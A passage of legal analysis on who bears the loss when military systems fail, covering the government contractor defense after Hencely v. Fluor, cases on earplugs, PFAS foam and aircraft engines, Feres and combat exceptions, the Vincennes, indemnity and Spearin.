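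Thomas also described *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government "directed" it to do the very thing at issue. Injured people will probably quote that word, because it sounds stricter than the rule in the lower courts, which protected the builder of the F-16 because the Air Force had studied and approved the company's own wiring design. But the opinion also repeats the three conditions from *Boyle*, including approval, and does not criticize the lower courts' product cases. It seems unlikely that the Court meant to overturn them.

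Justice Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, and that a state jury could not judge security at Bagram without judging military strategy. Taliban supporters had attacked the base repeatedly, but commanders still chose to hire Afghans and to admit a former Taliban member, accepting the risk for the sake of a larger goal. Alito did not defend battlefield preemption as the Fourth Circuit had stated it, and he thought *Boyle* was irrelevant because it concerned the government's interest in its purchases.

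Alito expected the trial to depend on those choices because Fluor planned to blame the military. Fluor's lawyers could demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. The court might also have to apply Afghan law, since the injury happened in Afghanistan. The majority thought the suit concerned only what Fluor had done against orders. Alito and the majority disagreed about whether a jury can separate a contractor's mistakes from the military decisions around them, which is harder when both contributed to the same injury.

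Alito also wrote that, if South Carolina law applies, Fluor could owe Hencely all of his compensatory damages even if the military was partly at fault, because the military is immune from suit. A builder without a defense may likewise have to pay for the buyer's share of a mistake. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor had been negligent.

### An earplug without a specification

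The military rarely buys products without any specification, but the Army once bought earplugs in bulk for years without writing one. The main account is Judge Casey Rodgers's 2020 order in *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida).

The Combat Arms Earplug had two ends, each with three flexible flanges. The olive end blocked steady noise. The yellow end held a filter, invented at a French-German research institute, that muffled gunfire but let speech through. In December 1997, Army officials met with the institute's staff and the earplug maker Aearo. Doug Ohlin, the manager of the Army's hearing conservation program, preferred the two-ended plug to two other proposals because it was easier to hand out and use.

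Aearo designed the plug without the Army's help and sent Ohlin 25 samples in March 1998. A year later he objected that it was too long for the Army's carrying case, might cause wind noise, and stuck out too far for a soldier to wear it with a Kevlar helmet. The last problem was "a show stopper". Ohlin had first asked for a bigger case, but Aearo's marketing director offered to take a quarter of an inch off the plug. The company made new drawings and samples, and Ohlin accepted the samples by mid-May 1999. He never saw any of the drawings, from which he could have learned that Aearo had removed only 0.184 inches.

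The Army placed its first order that July. In November, Aearo's staff realized that they had never tested how much sound this version of the plug blocked. Test results in an internal report of July 2000 showed that the olive end was too short to go in properly, especially in people with medium or large ear canals. The flanges on the end outside the ear could also spring back toward their original shape and loosen the plug, often without the wearer noticing. The testers got acceptable results by folding back the outer flanges before inserting the plug, which was not how Aearo had originally intended people to wear it.

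By the judge's account, the Army never received this report, although the parties disputed what else the company had told officials about its tests. The report came out in 2014 through a lawsuit involving a competitor, Moldex-Metric. 3M, which owned Aearo by then, stopped selling the plug in 2015. Moldex then sued 3M in the government's name under the False Claims Act, the law Roland LeBlanc had used against Raytheon. The United States joined that case and settled it in July 2018. Users of the plug later sued 3M over hearing damage, and 3M raised the government contractor defense.

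Rodgers rejected the defense for two independent reasons. First, Aearo had no contract with the Army when it designed or shortened the plug, and its later contracts did not govern the design. A company that designs something in the hope of selling it to the government is working for itself, and the government has no contract whose price the design could raise. Rodgers acknowledged that she had wrestled with this question, and she had to distinguish cases that 3M cited. In one, the builder of a training aircraft had patented the rudder system before the Air Force approved it, but the builder was working under a contract to design the aircraft.

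Second, even with a contract, the Army had not approved reasonably precise specifications. Ohlin wrote in 2006 that none existed. Aearo had nearly thirty pages of detailed drawings and descriptions but had shared none of them. 3M argued that a physical sample was "far better" than a drawing, but nothing in the record showed that Ohlin had meaningfully evaluated the second sample. He had complained about the plug's total length, while the lawsuits concerned its short stem and the position of its flanges. Aearo could have shortened the plug in several ways, and it chose the method on its own.

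The court did not decide whether the plug was defective, which 3M denied. It also did not address the warning condition, so the internal report had no effect on the outcome. If Army engineers had studied and approved the drawings in 1999, that condition could have decided the case.

3M also lost on the claim that it failed to warn users. In the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, a builder avoids liability for a missing warning only if the contract forbids the warning or prescribes warnings that conflict with those state law requires. Two Aearo employees remembered Ohlin asking them to leave instructions out of bulk boxes because military audiologists would train each user. Rodgers noted that the company could still have printed a warning on the outside of the boxes.

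She conceded that perhaps the Army should have set precise requirements before issuing the plugs to its troops. But that failure could not protect the company, because the defense exists to protect decisions the government made. A supplier is therefore more exposed to liability when its buyer does not set precise requirements.

### A class of chemicals

Most specifications fall somewhere between a complete set of approved blueprints and no specification at all. For example, the Navy's specification for firefighting foam described one ingredient in general terms, requiring "fluorocarbon surfactants" from 1969 until 2019, according to *Focus on Forever* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm King & Spalding. The term covers PFOS and PFOA, two long-lasting chemicals, but also several hundred related compounds.

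People living near airports, military bases and industrial sites sued the foam's makers, as did state and local governments, claiming that the foam had put PFOS and PFOA into groundwater and drinking water. In December 2018 a federal panel grouped the cases before Judge Richard Gergel in South Carolina and identified the contractor defense as one of their common questions, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *PFAS Government Contractor Defense*, written by lawyers whose firm represents New Mexico in the litigation. When the court ruled on the defense in September 2022, there were well over 2,000 cases, according to Carrier Management (2022), an insurance trade publication.

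The makers asked Gergel to accept the defense without a trial. Legal Newsline's *PFAS makers fight lawsuits as government still requires its use* quotes their argument that the specification expressed the military's own judgment that foam must contain fluorocarbon surfactants with particular properties. This argument had some support. Although the military deleted the word "fluorocarbon" from the specification in 2019, an official at the Naval Research Laboratory later called the change a "political move" because no foam without fluorocarbons could yet do the job.

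Gergel refused. According to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *PFAS Litigation Update*, the specification did not name particular surfactants, and the parties disputed whether the makers had told federal agencies about the health and environmental risks in time. A company can therefore fall short on two conditions at once if it chose the harmful compound itself from a permitted class and knew more about that compound than its customer did.

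The ruling was provisional. Gergel had to read the evidence in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs, as DiGiannantonio (2022) points out in *Judge Denies 3M's Attempts To Invoke The Government Contractor Defense*. The makers could raise the defense again later, so Reed Smith's *PFAS lawsuit survives initial attempt at government contractor defense* treats the ruling as the end of only a first attempt.

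The foam falls between Scalia's air conditioner and Boyle's helicopter. If a maker could have met the specification with a less harmful compound, it could have obeyed both the Navy and state law. If every compound that put out fires well enough was about as harmful, the Navy had in effect required the harm, whether or not its specification named PFOS. The answer depends on chemistry as much as on the specification's wording, and it may have changed over the fifty years as makers developed new compounds.

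### Engines that stopped in ice and sand

Two aircraft cases went the other way, although in both an engine failed in conditions that the military expected its aircraft to survive.

In February 2007, an Army MH-47E Chinook helicopter was flying troops to Bagram through snow, rain and ice when one of its two engines suddenly stopped. The crash killed eight servicemen and severely injured 14. Survivors and families sued Boeing, which had designed the airframe, and the companies responsible for the engine and its controls. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them in *Getz v. The Boeing Co* (2011).

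Investigators disagreed about the cause. The Army's initial inquiry suggested that an electrical fault had shut down the computer that controlled the fuel flow. A second inquiry, conducted mainly by the manufacturers, suggested that the engine had taken in too much water and ice and lost its flame, and that an ignition system able to relight it automatically might have prevented the crash. The court therefore had to consider the ignition system and the engine controls separately.

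The specification explicitly addressed the ignition system. Honeywell, which built the engine, had submitted detailed plans containing the sentence "Continuous duty ignition capability is not provided." The Army's aviation engineers reviewed the company's analyses and test plans, attended design meetings, and approved the plans. They knew that automatic relighting was available and chose to do without it. A written statement that a feature is absent protects a builder far better than no mention of the feature, even though the delivered engine is the same either way.

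The engine controls were more open to dispute. Goodrich, which was responsible for them, had given the Army diagrams, descriptions of how the computer monitored faults, and troubleshooting algorithms. But the approved document left "actual implementations" to the designer's discretion unless it stated otherwise. The families argued that the government could not have decided what it had expressly left to the company. The court disagreed, because the clause allowed discretion only within a detailed design that Army engineers had tested and at one point rejected until Goodrich addressed their concerns. So a builder can make some choices itself without losing the defense. The court did not identify a particular choice that had caused the electrical fault, and it might have found the case harder if the evidence had pointed to one the Army never saw.

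The families also argued that the controls were a stock product because Britain's Royal Air Force already had a similar system. The court rejected this argument because the Army had studied the controls before approving them, whereas an officer who orders a stock product by model number does not study it first.

Finally, the families pointed out that the Army had contracted for a helicopter that could keep flying in such weather and could safely lose one engine. The court dismissed these requirements as general performance goals, much as the Eleventh Circuit had dismissed the general ban on chafing in the F-16 case. The rule puts injured people at a disadvantage. Here, a line of technical detail helped the builder, but the families got no help from the requirement closest to what the Army wanted, which was safe flight in bad weather.

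A later case tested the same rule on a condition the specification had omitted. On May 17, 2015, a Marine Corps Osprey, an aircraft that takes off and lands like a helicopter, tried to land at a training area on Oahu. Its rotors raised a cloud of sand that surrounded it for about 35 seconds. The crew climbed away and tried again, and this time the sand surrounded the aircraft for about 45 seconds. One engine failed, and the aircraft fell from 110 feet. Lance Corporal Matthew Determan died, and his parents sued Boeing, Bell and Eaton.

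The district court's opinion, on case.law, describes an air cleaner designed to remove sand before it reached the engine. The Navy had negotiated how efficient it should be, reviewed tests of a full-scale model between 1986 and 1988, and authorized a single configuration. It knew that barrier filters would stop more sand but reduce engine performance more, so it chose a system that separated particles from the moving air. Determan's parents did not deny most of this, but they argued that the sand on Oahu was reactive, that it had built up inside the engine instead of just wearing it down, and that the Navy had never specified how the air cleaner should handle such sand.

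The judge ruled for the builders, reasoning that the government had to approve the design of the air cleaner but did not have to specify the particular function that failed. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2019 in a short memorandum, reproduced as FindLaw's *Determan v. The Boeing Company*, because *Boyle* does not require a builder to get the government's consent for every possible defect or alternative design. The memorandum does not bind later courts, but it follows from *Getz* and the harness case.

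The Osprey case shows how much can depend on the test conditions that a specification names. The parents produced a company document from October 2015 that compared the air cleaner with a barrier filter. They said it showed that the air cleaner fell short of the Navy's efficiency requirement. The builders answered that the comparison had not used the test sand that the specification required, and the judge accepted this and disregarded the document. Conformity depended on how the air cleaner performed with the specified sand, even if it performed differently with the sand on Oahu.

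After an earlier Osprey accident, in 2013, the Navy added a warning to the flight manual that hovering in dust or landing repeatedly in poor visibility could cause an engine to fail. It also warned that more than 60 seconds of continued operation in a dust cloud could shut an engine down. Neither cloud on Oahu lasted that long, although together they lasted about 80 seconds. The warning still helped the builders, because it proved that the Navy knew about the risk and had chosen to change its instructions and keep the existing air cleaner.

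### Missing features and missing conditions

Silence had such different effects in these cases because the specifications omitted different things.

| Product | What the specification omitted | Could the builder change the feature on its own? | What happened to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earplug | Everything; none existed | Yes | Failed |
| Firefighting foam | The particular surfactant | Disputed | Judge refused to accept it before trial |
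| Chinook ignition | Little; it recorded the absence of continuous ignition | No | Succeeded |
| Osprey air cleaner | Reactive sand | No, the Navy had authorized one configuration | Succeeded |

The third column shows whether the contractor could have made the product safer without breaking its contract, which is the test from Scalia's air conditioner example. Aearo could have made a longer stem or different flanges without breaking a promise to the Army, but Boeing and Bell needed the Navy's permission to fit a barrier filter to the Osprey. A jury that demanded a filter would have contradicted the Navy's choice, even though the Navy did not have reactive sand in mind when it chose.

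The builder is usually exposed to liability if the specification omits the dangerous feature, but usually not if it describes the feature and omits only the condition in which the feature fails, at least if officials studied the feature. No court has stated the distinction in quite these terms, but it fits the results of the cases and follows from the rule that officials must evaluate a feature but need not notice its defect.

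The distinction is less clear than it looks, because lawyers can describe the same failure either way. In the Determans' case, the defect was "an air cleaner that lets in too much sand" to the builders and "an air cleaner with no protection against reactive sand" to the family. The Navy had considered the first problem but perhaps never the second. Justice Thomas's sentence about specifications that are silent on "the complained-of defect" does not settle which description a court should use. After *Hencely*, a family in the same position could argue that the defect is whatever the lawsuit complains of, so the specification was silent. A builder would answer that this reading would nearly abolish the defense, since no specification addresses a danger that nobody foresaw. The builder seems to have the better argument under *Boyle*, where the Court protected a design choice without asking whether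 officials had foreseen the accident.

When a specification is silent about a defect, the government's later purchases can also help the builder, but only if the government knows about the defect. In the rudder system case, which Rodgers discusses in her earplug order, the Air Force learned that some of the system's rods were bending and ordered replacements of the same design. The Eleventh Circuit treated that order as an informed decision about a known problem. The Army also kept buying the earplug for years, but it did not have the company's test report, so it could not make a comparable decision.

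At Dhahran, the omitted condition was probably running time, and the dangerous feature was how the Patriot calculated time. If Army engineers had reviewed the 24-bit arithmetic in detail and approved it for a system they expected to move every few hours, Raytheon would have resembled the makers of the Osprey, and the lack of a term about 100-hour operation would probably not have exposed it to liability. If the Army had required only a certain tracking accuracy and left the arithmetic to the company, Raytheon would have been closer to the maker of the air conditioner. The chances of the 28 dead soldiers' families against the company would therefore have depended on whether Army engineers had reviewed and approved the arithmetic.

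## Can the injured person or the builder recover from the government?

If the builder has a good defense, an injured person may seek compensation from the government that bought the system. Whether they recover usually depends less on how careless the government was than on who they are and where the injury happened.

### Service members

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government over injuries "incident to service." Courts have applied the bar to medical malpractice, sexual assault and car accidents in the United States.

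The *Feres* rule can bar a suit even over a traffic accident on a service member's way home to lunch. On April 15, 2021, Air Force Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck left work at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri and was riding his motorcycle home to eat with his family. A civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a government van in front of him, killing him. She pleaded guilty in a criminal case and later accepted all the blame, but his widow sued the government and lost under *Feres*. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the widow's appeal. Justices Sotomayor and Thomas (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, both criticized the rule, but only Thomas wanted to take the case.

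When the Court last ruled on *Feres*, in 1987, it gave three reasons for keeping the doctrine. First, the relationship between the government and its forces is distinctively federal, so state injury law fits it poorly. Second, service members and their families already receive disability and death benefits by statute. Third, lawsuits would draw judges into sensitive military matters and weaken discipline. For most families, the statutory benefits are the closest thing to damages they will get. A family can collect them without proving negligence, but it cannot ask a court for more.

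Thomas finds no basis for the rule in the Federal Tort Claims Act, whose only military exception is for combatant activities in time of war. Nearly all earlier drafts denied recovery to members of the armed forces, but Congress left that term out of the version it passed. He also doesn't think benefits are enough to bar a suit, because a year before *Feres* the Court let an off-duty serviceman sue over a collision with an Army truck even though the law provided benefits. As for discipline, it is hard to see what military decision a judge would have had to second-guess in Beck's case.

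Sotomayor agreed that the rule is difficult to justify and has caused "deeply unfair results". She voted to keep it because it interprets a statute that Congress can amend and has considered amending many times since 1987. In 2019 the House passed an amendment on the subject, but the final law only allowed the military to pay certain malpractice claims.

Justice Gorsuch also voted to hear the case, but it got only two of the four votes it needed. Nine months earlier, the Court had declined to hear another challenge, *Carter v. United States*, and Thomas (2025) dissented. In *When You Are Injured on Active Duty*, Wright (2026), a retired Navy lawyer, says he believes the Court decided *Feres* wrongly but thinks it is very unlikely to reconsider.

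Under this rule, the Dhahran families could not have sued the Army even if its delay in delivering the corrected Patriot software had been negligent. Winston Hencely, the soldier injured at Bagram, did not sue the government.

### American civilians

If a civilian had been riding Beck's motorcycle, the family would have had what Thomas calls an "open-and-shut" case. Before 1946, such a family would have needed a member of Congress to push through a private bill. The Federal Tort Claims Act now makes the government liable to the same extent as a private individual in similar circumstances, except that it does not owe punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992) lists suits that courts have allowed, including ones over a badly run lighthouse, negligent firefighting, and an air disaster during a military training mission.

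But the act's exception for discretionary functions still protects the government's choice of design for military equipment. A civilian therefore has a much better chance with a complaint about how someone used a system than with one about the design the government chose.

Suppose a self-driving Army truck hits a pedestrian in Ohio because its vision software fails when the sun is low, a condition the specification never mentioned. If the soldier supervising the truck was looking at a phone, the pedestrian has an ordinary negligence claim. If the soldier did everything right, the pedestrian's claim has to rest on the Army's choice of specification or its decision to use the truck without testing it in low sun. The government would argue that both decisions were discretionary, and it would probably succeed on the specification. Its argument on testing would be weaker if an Army rule had required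 the test, because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

The pedestrian could also sue the builder, but the contractor defense in *Boyle* is based on the same exception. If Army engineers had studied and approved the vision software, their approval could defeat the claims against both the government and the builder. The pedestrian would then bear the loss, although neither the Army nor the builder had considered low sun.

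### Foreign civilians and the Vincennes

Two more exceptions make it very hard for foreign civilians to sue over American military operations. The act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which also bars most Americans injured abroad from suing. It also excludes claims that arise from combatant activities, wherever they take place.

*Koohi*, the leading example of the second exception, involved a computerized weapon. On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes, a Navy cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Minutes after the cruiser opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

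The ship carried the Aegis air-defense system. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that Aegis marked the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and that the crew trusted the label despite contradictory data, such as the aircraft's size. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently. They also sued several companies that had helped build Aegis, alleging that defects in its design had contributed to the mistake. The trial court dismissed both claims and the Ninth Circuit affirmed, so neither court decided whether the design was defective.

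The court held that judges can review a decision made in battle, at least when the plaintiffs seek only money, and rejected the government's argument that they cannot. But it found that the combatant activities exception barred the claim. The exception applied even though Congress had not declared war on Iran, because American forces had been fighting a significant series of engagements on the president's orders. It also applied whether or not the crew had been careful, because it depends on the nature of the act, and firing a missile in perceived self-defense is plainly a combatant activity.

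The judges gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted this result. Liability makes people cautious, and Congress did not want caution when boldness might be necessary. War has countless innocent victims, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few whom American forces hurt through negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for what they do to protect their own lives.

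These reasons apply less well to an engineer who has years to design a display than to a captain who has minutes to decide. The court said the companies could not claim the government's immunity, but it still held that federal law preempted the claims. It reasoned that during combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force, and that a suit against the makers of Aegis would create such a duty indirectly. But the court also accepted that Aegis existed partly to protect American sailors. A sailor who died because the system failed to stop a missile would not have been the U.S. military's target, so *Koohi* would not obviously prevent the family from suing the builder.

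### What *Hencely* leaves of *Koohi*

The Supreme Court's decision about the Bagram bombing does not help the relatives of people like the passengers on Flight 655 sue the government. Its effect on their claims against builders is less clear. Justice Thomas wrote that the combatant activities exception protects only the government, but *Koohi* had used it to protect companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the exception now preempts a suit only if the contractor's conduct can be considered the government's own. It names two appeals courts as examples of those whose broader tests no longer stand, but does not name the Ninth Circuit, which decided *Koohi*.

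The Navy fired on the airliner, but the relatives' claim against the builders was about the design of Aegis. If Navy engineers had chosen or approved the way Aegis labeled aircraft, that was the Navy's decision too, and the builders would have the ordinary defense from *Boyle*. If the Navy had left the labels to the companies, the relatives would have a stronger argument today than in 1992. The builders could answer that Fluor had violated its instructions, whereas the relatives in *Koohi* complained only of a bad design. A court could also reach the 1992 result by holding that state injury law itself imposes no duty on a weapon maker toward the weapon's targets.

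The makers of a major combat system would probably still win, since the military tends to review such systems closely. But they might have to prove that the military reviewed the feature in question, which *Koohi* did not require. This could be much harder to prove for a targeting model that a company trained largely on its own.

### Payment without liability

A government can pay people it does not legally owe. Judge Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result in *Koohi*, noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates while taking care not to admit wrongdoing. Such payments, often called condolence payments, are discretionary, so a family that receives nothing, or finds the amount insulting, has no right to more.

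International law also leaves some injured civilians without a remedy. As Crootof explains, nobody is criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone acted willfully, and a state is responsible only for an internationally wrongful act. An honest mistake may be neither willful nor internationally wrongful. Even when a court convicts a person or holds a state responsible, the injured civilians are not guaranteed compensation.

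Families in Minab, in southeastern Iran, are now in this position. At least one American missile hit a primary school there on February 28, 2026, according to an Associated Press investigation, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026). Most of the dead were children. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report on the strike until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026), and it seems not to have released the report since.

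The findings are known only through press reports. Just Security, a national security law website, describes a preliminary inquiry that blamed an outdated entry in military targeting data. An analyst had noticed changes at the strike site in 2019, but the tool that recorded the note was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relies on a Los Angeles Times report. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources for the claim that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

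It remains unclear what part AI played in the strike. According to The Decoder, the military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. No published finding establishes that Maven suggested the school. In March, unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The exceptions for combat and foreign countries would bar a suit against the United States whether or not AI contributed. To sue a software company, the families would need evidence that its product contributed to the strike, but the reported failures concern the government's records and its decision not to check them.

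### Can a builder pass the bill to the government?

Sometimes the builder has no defense and pays for an accident that was partly the government's fault. The builder may then ask the government for reimbursement, called indemnity.

On June 9, 1973, the ejection system of an F-100 fighter malfunctioned in a midair emergency and permanently injured the pilot, Captain John Donham of the National Guard. Stencel Aero Engineering had made the system to government specifications, using some components that the government supplied. When Donham sued, Stencel argued that under Missouri law the United States should reimburse Stencel for any damages the company had to pay him.

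The Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Stencel Aero Engineering Corp. v. United States* (1977). *Feres* barred Donham from suing the government, and the Court held that the same rule barred Stencel's indemnity claim. A trial over indemnity would have involved second-guessing military orders just as much as a trial over Donham's own claim. Letting Stencel collect would also have made the government pay indirectly for an injury it did not have to pay for directly.

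If Fluor has to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages, as Justice Alito warned it might, *Stencel* suggests that Fluor could not use injury law to recover the military's share from the government. Raytheon would have had the same problem if the Dhahran families had sued it and won.

A builder has better prospects if the victim was a civilian employee of the government. Federal workers receive fixed compensation for injuries at work and give up the right to sue the government in return. In a 1983 case brought by Lockheed, the Supreme Court held that this bar on suing applies to workers and their relatives, but not to a builder seeking indemnity. The builder still needs a legal ground for its claim. The government may therefore have to share the cost of a civilian Navy engineer's death, but not of a sailor's death in the same accident.

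### Agent Orange and the missing promise

Two makers of Agent Orange, Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, relied on contract law when they asked the government to repay their settlement and legal costs. Vietnam veterans had sued the manufacturers over illnesses and birth defects, and the companies settled in 1984, four years before *Boyle* established the contractor defense. One company's share was about $18 million, according to an earlier decision in the repayment dispute, *Hercules Inc. v. United States*.

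When the government supplies detailed specifications, it implicitly promises that a builder who follows them can perform the contract satisfactorily. The companies argued that this promise should extend to claims by outsiders. They also argued that the circumstances implied a separate promise to indemnify them. In Thompson's case, the government had ordered the company to produce the herbicide under threat of civil and criminal fines, dictated the specifications, known more about the hazards than the company did, and taken over part of its processing facilities.

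The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). The promise about specifications covers the builder's performance, not later claims by third parties. The government did not implicitly agree to indemnify Thompson, even by compelling it to perform. The Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids federal officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so a court will not readily infer that an official made an open-ended promise to pay for lawsuits.

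Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the companies could not have insured against risks nobody could have known about, or included them in the price, according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996). He also wanted a trial on what the parties had actually agreed. His first point has some force for omitted conditions, since a builder cannot price a danger it has not imagined. But in many cases the government had not imagined the danger either, and under the majority's rule builders at least know to ask for protection before they sign.

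### Indemnity in writing

Courts enforce the government's express promises. In 2014 a federal appeals court made the government reimburse oil companies for cleaning up pollution from aviation gasoline they had produced during the Second World War. Crowell & Moring's *Payback* explains that the promise was in a clause headed "Taxes".

A defense contractor's main route to recovery today is Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that authorizes "extraordinary contractual actions" for national defense. It lets certain agencies agree to indemnify a contractor despite the usual limits on spending promises. The standard clause covers third-party claims for death, injury and property damage, but only if they result from a risk that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear", and only to the extent that insurance does not pay. Route Fifty suggested in 1996 that companies in a "new and unproved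 area" might ask for such indemnity, and much military AI fits that description.

An indemnity may not cover harm in conditions the specification omitted, because its definition of the risk can omit the cause of the harm too. A clause that covers "detonation of the warhead" would not cover a targeting model that misreads vehicles in fog. The builder would want broad wording, such as "any erroneous output", but the government would be reluctant to accept it because that wording could make the government responsible for nearly every mistake the builder made.

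An indemnity can provide public money to pay a victim's claim, whereas a successful defense in court leaves the victim unpaid. Crootof's statement that military contractors "are indemnified from product liability" is too broad if it means that the government has promised to pay their damages. An AI company has an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 only if its own contract includes one. Agencies keep records of such decisions. For example, the Department of Defense's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions to Facilitate the National Defense*, a report to Congress, lists the actions the department approved and denied in 1996.

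*Hencely* has made these clauses more attractive. David Panzer, a lawyer for government contractors, told Bloomberg Law (*Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, 2026) that companies may push for indemnity in negotiations and will otherwise have to build the risk into their prices. Another lawyer, Robert Wagman, thought the decision "does not change anything". Alex Sarria complained that the military asks contractors to support almost everything it does without always telling them how, which makes it hard to show that their conduct was the military's own. If Panzer is right about prices, the government will pay for some of the risk in advance, whether or not anyone is injured.

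The table gives the usual results for harm connected with a military system. The rows on civilians suing the government apply to civilians who were in the United States, except where combat is mentioned.

| Claimant | Defendant | Usual result | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service member injured in service | Government | *Feres* bars the suit | The victim, apart from military benefits |
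| Service member or civilian injured by a design | Builder | The contractor defense succeeds if officials approved the dangerous feature and the other conditions hold | The victim if it succeeds; the builder if it fails and the victim proves the claim |
| Civilian injured by careless operation | Government | The suit can succeed | The government |
| Civilian injured by the government's choice of design or specification | Government | The discretionary exception usually bars the suit | The victim, unless the builder is liable |
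| Foreign civilian injured in combat abroad | Government | The combat and foreign-country exceptions bar the suit | The victim, unless the government chooses to pay |
| Foreign civilian targeted by mistake in combat | Builder | *Koohi* bars the suit, but its standing after *Hencely* is uncertain | Usually the victim |
| Builder that paid a service member | Government | *Stencel* bars indemnity under injury law | The builder, unless its contract includes an indemnity |
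| Builder that settled claims over a product made to government specifications | Government | *Hercules* rejects an implied promise to repay | The builder, unless its contract includes an indemnity |

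## Who bears the loss under the contract itself?

When a system fails, the government may also lose an aircraft or a building, or have paid for a product that doesn't work. Whether the builder owes the government anything for that loss depends on the contract and on the promises that courts read into it. The defenses in *Boyle* and *Yearsley* don't settle the question, because they concern suits by outsiders.

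### A sewer at the Brooklyn Navy Yard

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin, a contractor, agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800, following the government's plans. A six-foot brick sewer crossed the site. The plans required him to reroute part of it and specified the new section's location, dimensions and materials. He built the section as specified, and the government accepted it.

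About a year later, heavy rain at high tide forced water up the sewer, which broke in several places and flooded the excavation. This happened because a dam at least five feet high in a connecting sewer pushed most of the water into the one Spearin had moved. The dam was not on any of the plans, and neither he nor the officials in charge knew it existed. The officials knew the sewers had overflowed in earlier years, but nobody told Spearin.

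Repairing the sewer would have cost about $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government took responsibility for the damage and the risk of more. After fifteen months of investigation and letters, the Navy canceled the contract. By then he had spent $210,939.18 and received $129,758.32. The courts awarded him the difference plus the $60,000 profit he would have made, a total of $141,180.86.

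Justice Brandeis started from the rule that someone who agrees to do a job for a fixed price gets no extra money if it turns out to be harder than expected. But a builder who has to follow the buyer's plans is not responsible for defects in those plans. By prescribing the sewer in such detail, the government had implicitly promised that a sewer built that way would be adequate. Clauses that required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans did not cancel this promise. He had to report discrepancies in the drawings, but he did not have to research the history of the area or judge whether the government's sewer would be adequate.

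In United States v. Spearin, the plans omitted a dam, and the government bore the loss because it had prescribed the sewer that failed. Justice Brandeis noted that Spearin might have borne the risk if the contract had not provided for moving the sewer. The makers of the Osprey aircraft escaped liability in an injury suit for a similar reason.

Courts still rely on *Spearin*. Go Syfert's *United States v. Spearin* lists later cases that cite it, including a 2025 case from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most disputes over federal contracts. But in *Hercules*, a case involving the makers of Agent Orange, the court held that the promise does not cover what a builder owes to people outside the contract.

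### When the buyer asks only for a result

If a contract sets a result and leaves the method open, the buyer supplies no design and so can't be promising that one will work. The builder picks the method, usually is better placed to know its weaknesses, and can include the risk in its price. Brandeis's starting rule then applies, and the builder bears the risk of unexpected difficulties.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, treats warranties in the same way. A warranty is a promise to correct defects that appear after delivery. Under the current text on quality assurance, *FAR Overhaul*, a warranty on a product the government designed usually covers only bad materials, bad workmanship and departures from the specification. If the government did not specify the design, the warranty also covers "the usefulness of the design".

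In *Blake Construction v. United States* (1993), the Federal Circuit held that whether a specification is a design or performance specification depends on what it requires of the builder, not on its label, and that a single contract can dictate some matters and leave others to the builder's discretion. A court therefore has to identify the requirement connected to the failure and determine how much choice it left the builder. If the Navy had fixed the diameter of Spearin's sewer but let him choose the mortar, the Navy would have been responsible for a pipe that was too narrow and Spearin for mortar that dissolved.

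Sorting requirements this way doesn't help when two of them conflict over the same feature. Suppose the Army had required both a 24-bit clock for the Patriot and a tracking accuracy that such a clock could not maintain for 100 hours. Raytheon could have cited the first requirement and the Army the second.

### A standard that was wrong by a factor of ten

This kind of conflict arose in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables* (2017), a UK Supreme Court case about wind turbines. According to the court's press summary, E.ON hired MT Højgaard to design and install the foundations for two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth. The contract required MT Højgaard to follow J101, an international design standard published by an independent certification agency. A value in one of the standard's formulas was wrong by a factor of about ten, so engineers who relied on it greatly overestimated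 the foundations' strength. The foundations began to fail shortly after the project was finished, and the repairs cost €26.25 million.

The trial judge found that Højgaard had not been negligent but still held it liable, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains. The technical requirements also said that the design must ensure "a lifetime of twenty years in every aspect without planned replacement". The Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge's decision because it thought the duty to follow J101 should prevail over the lifetime requirement.

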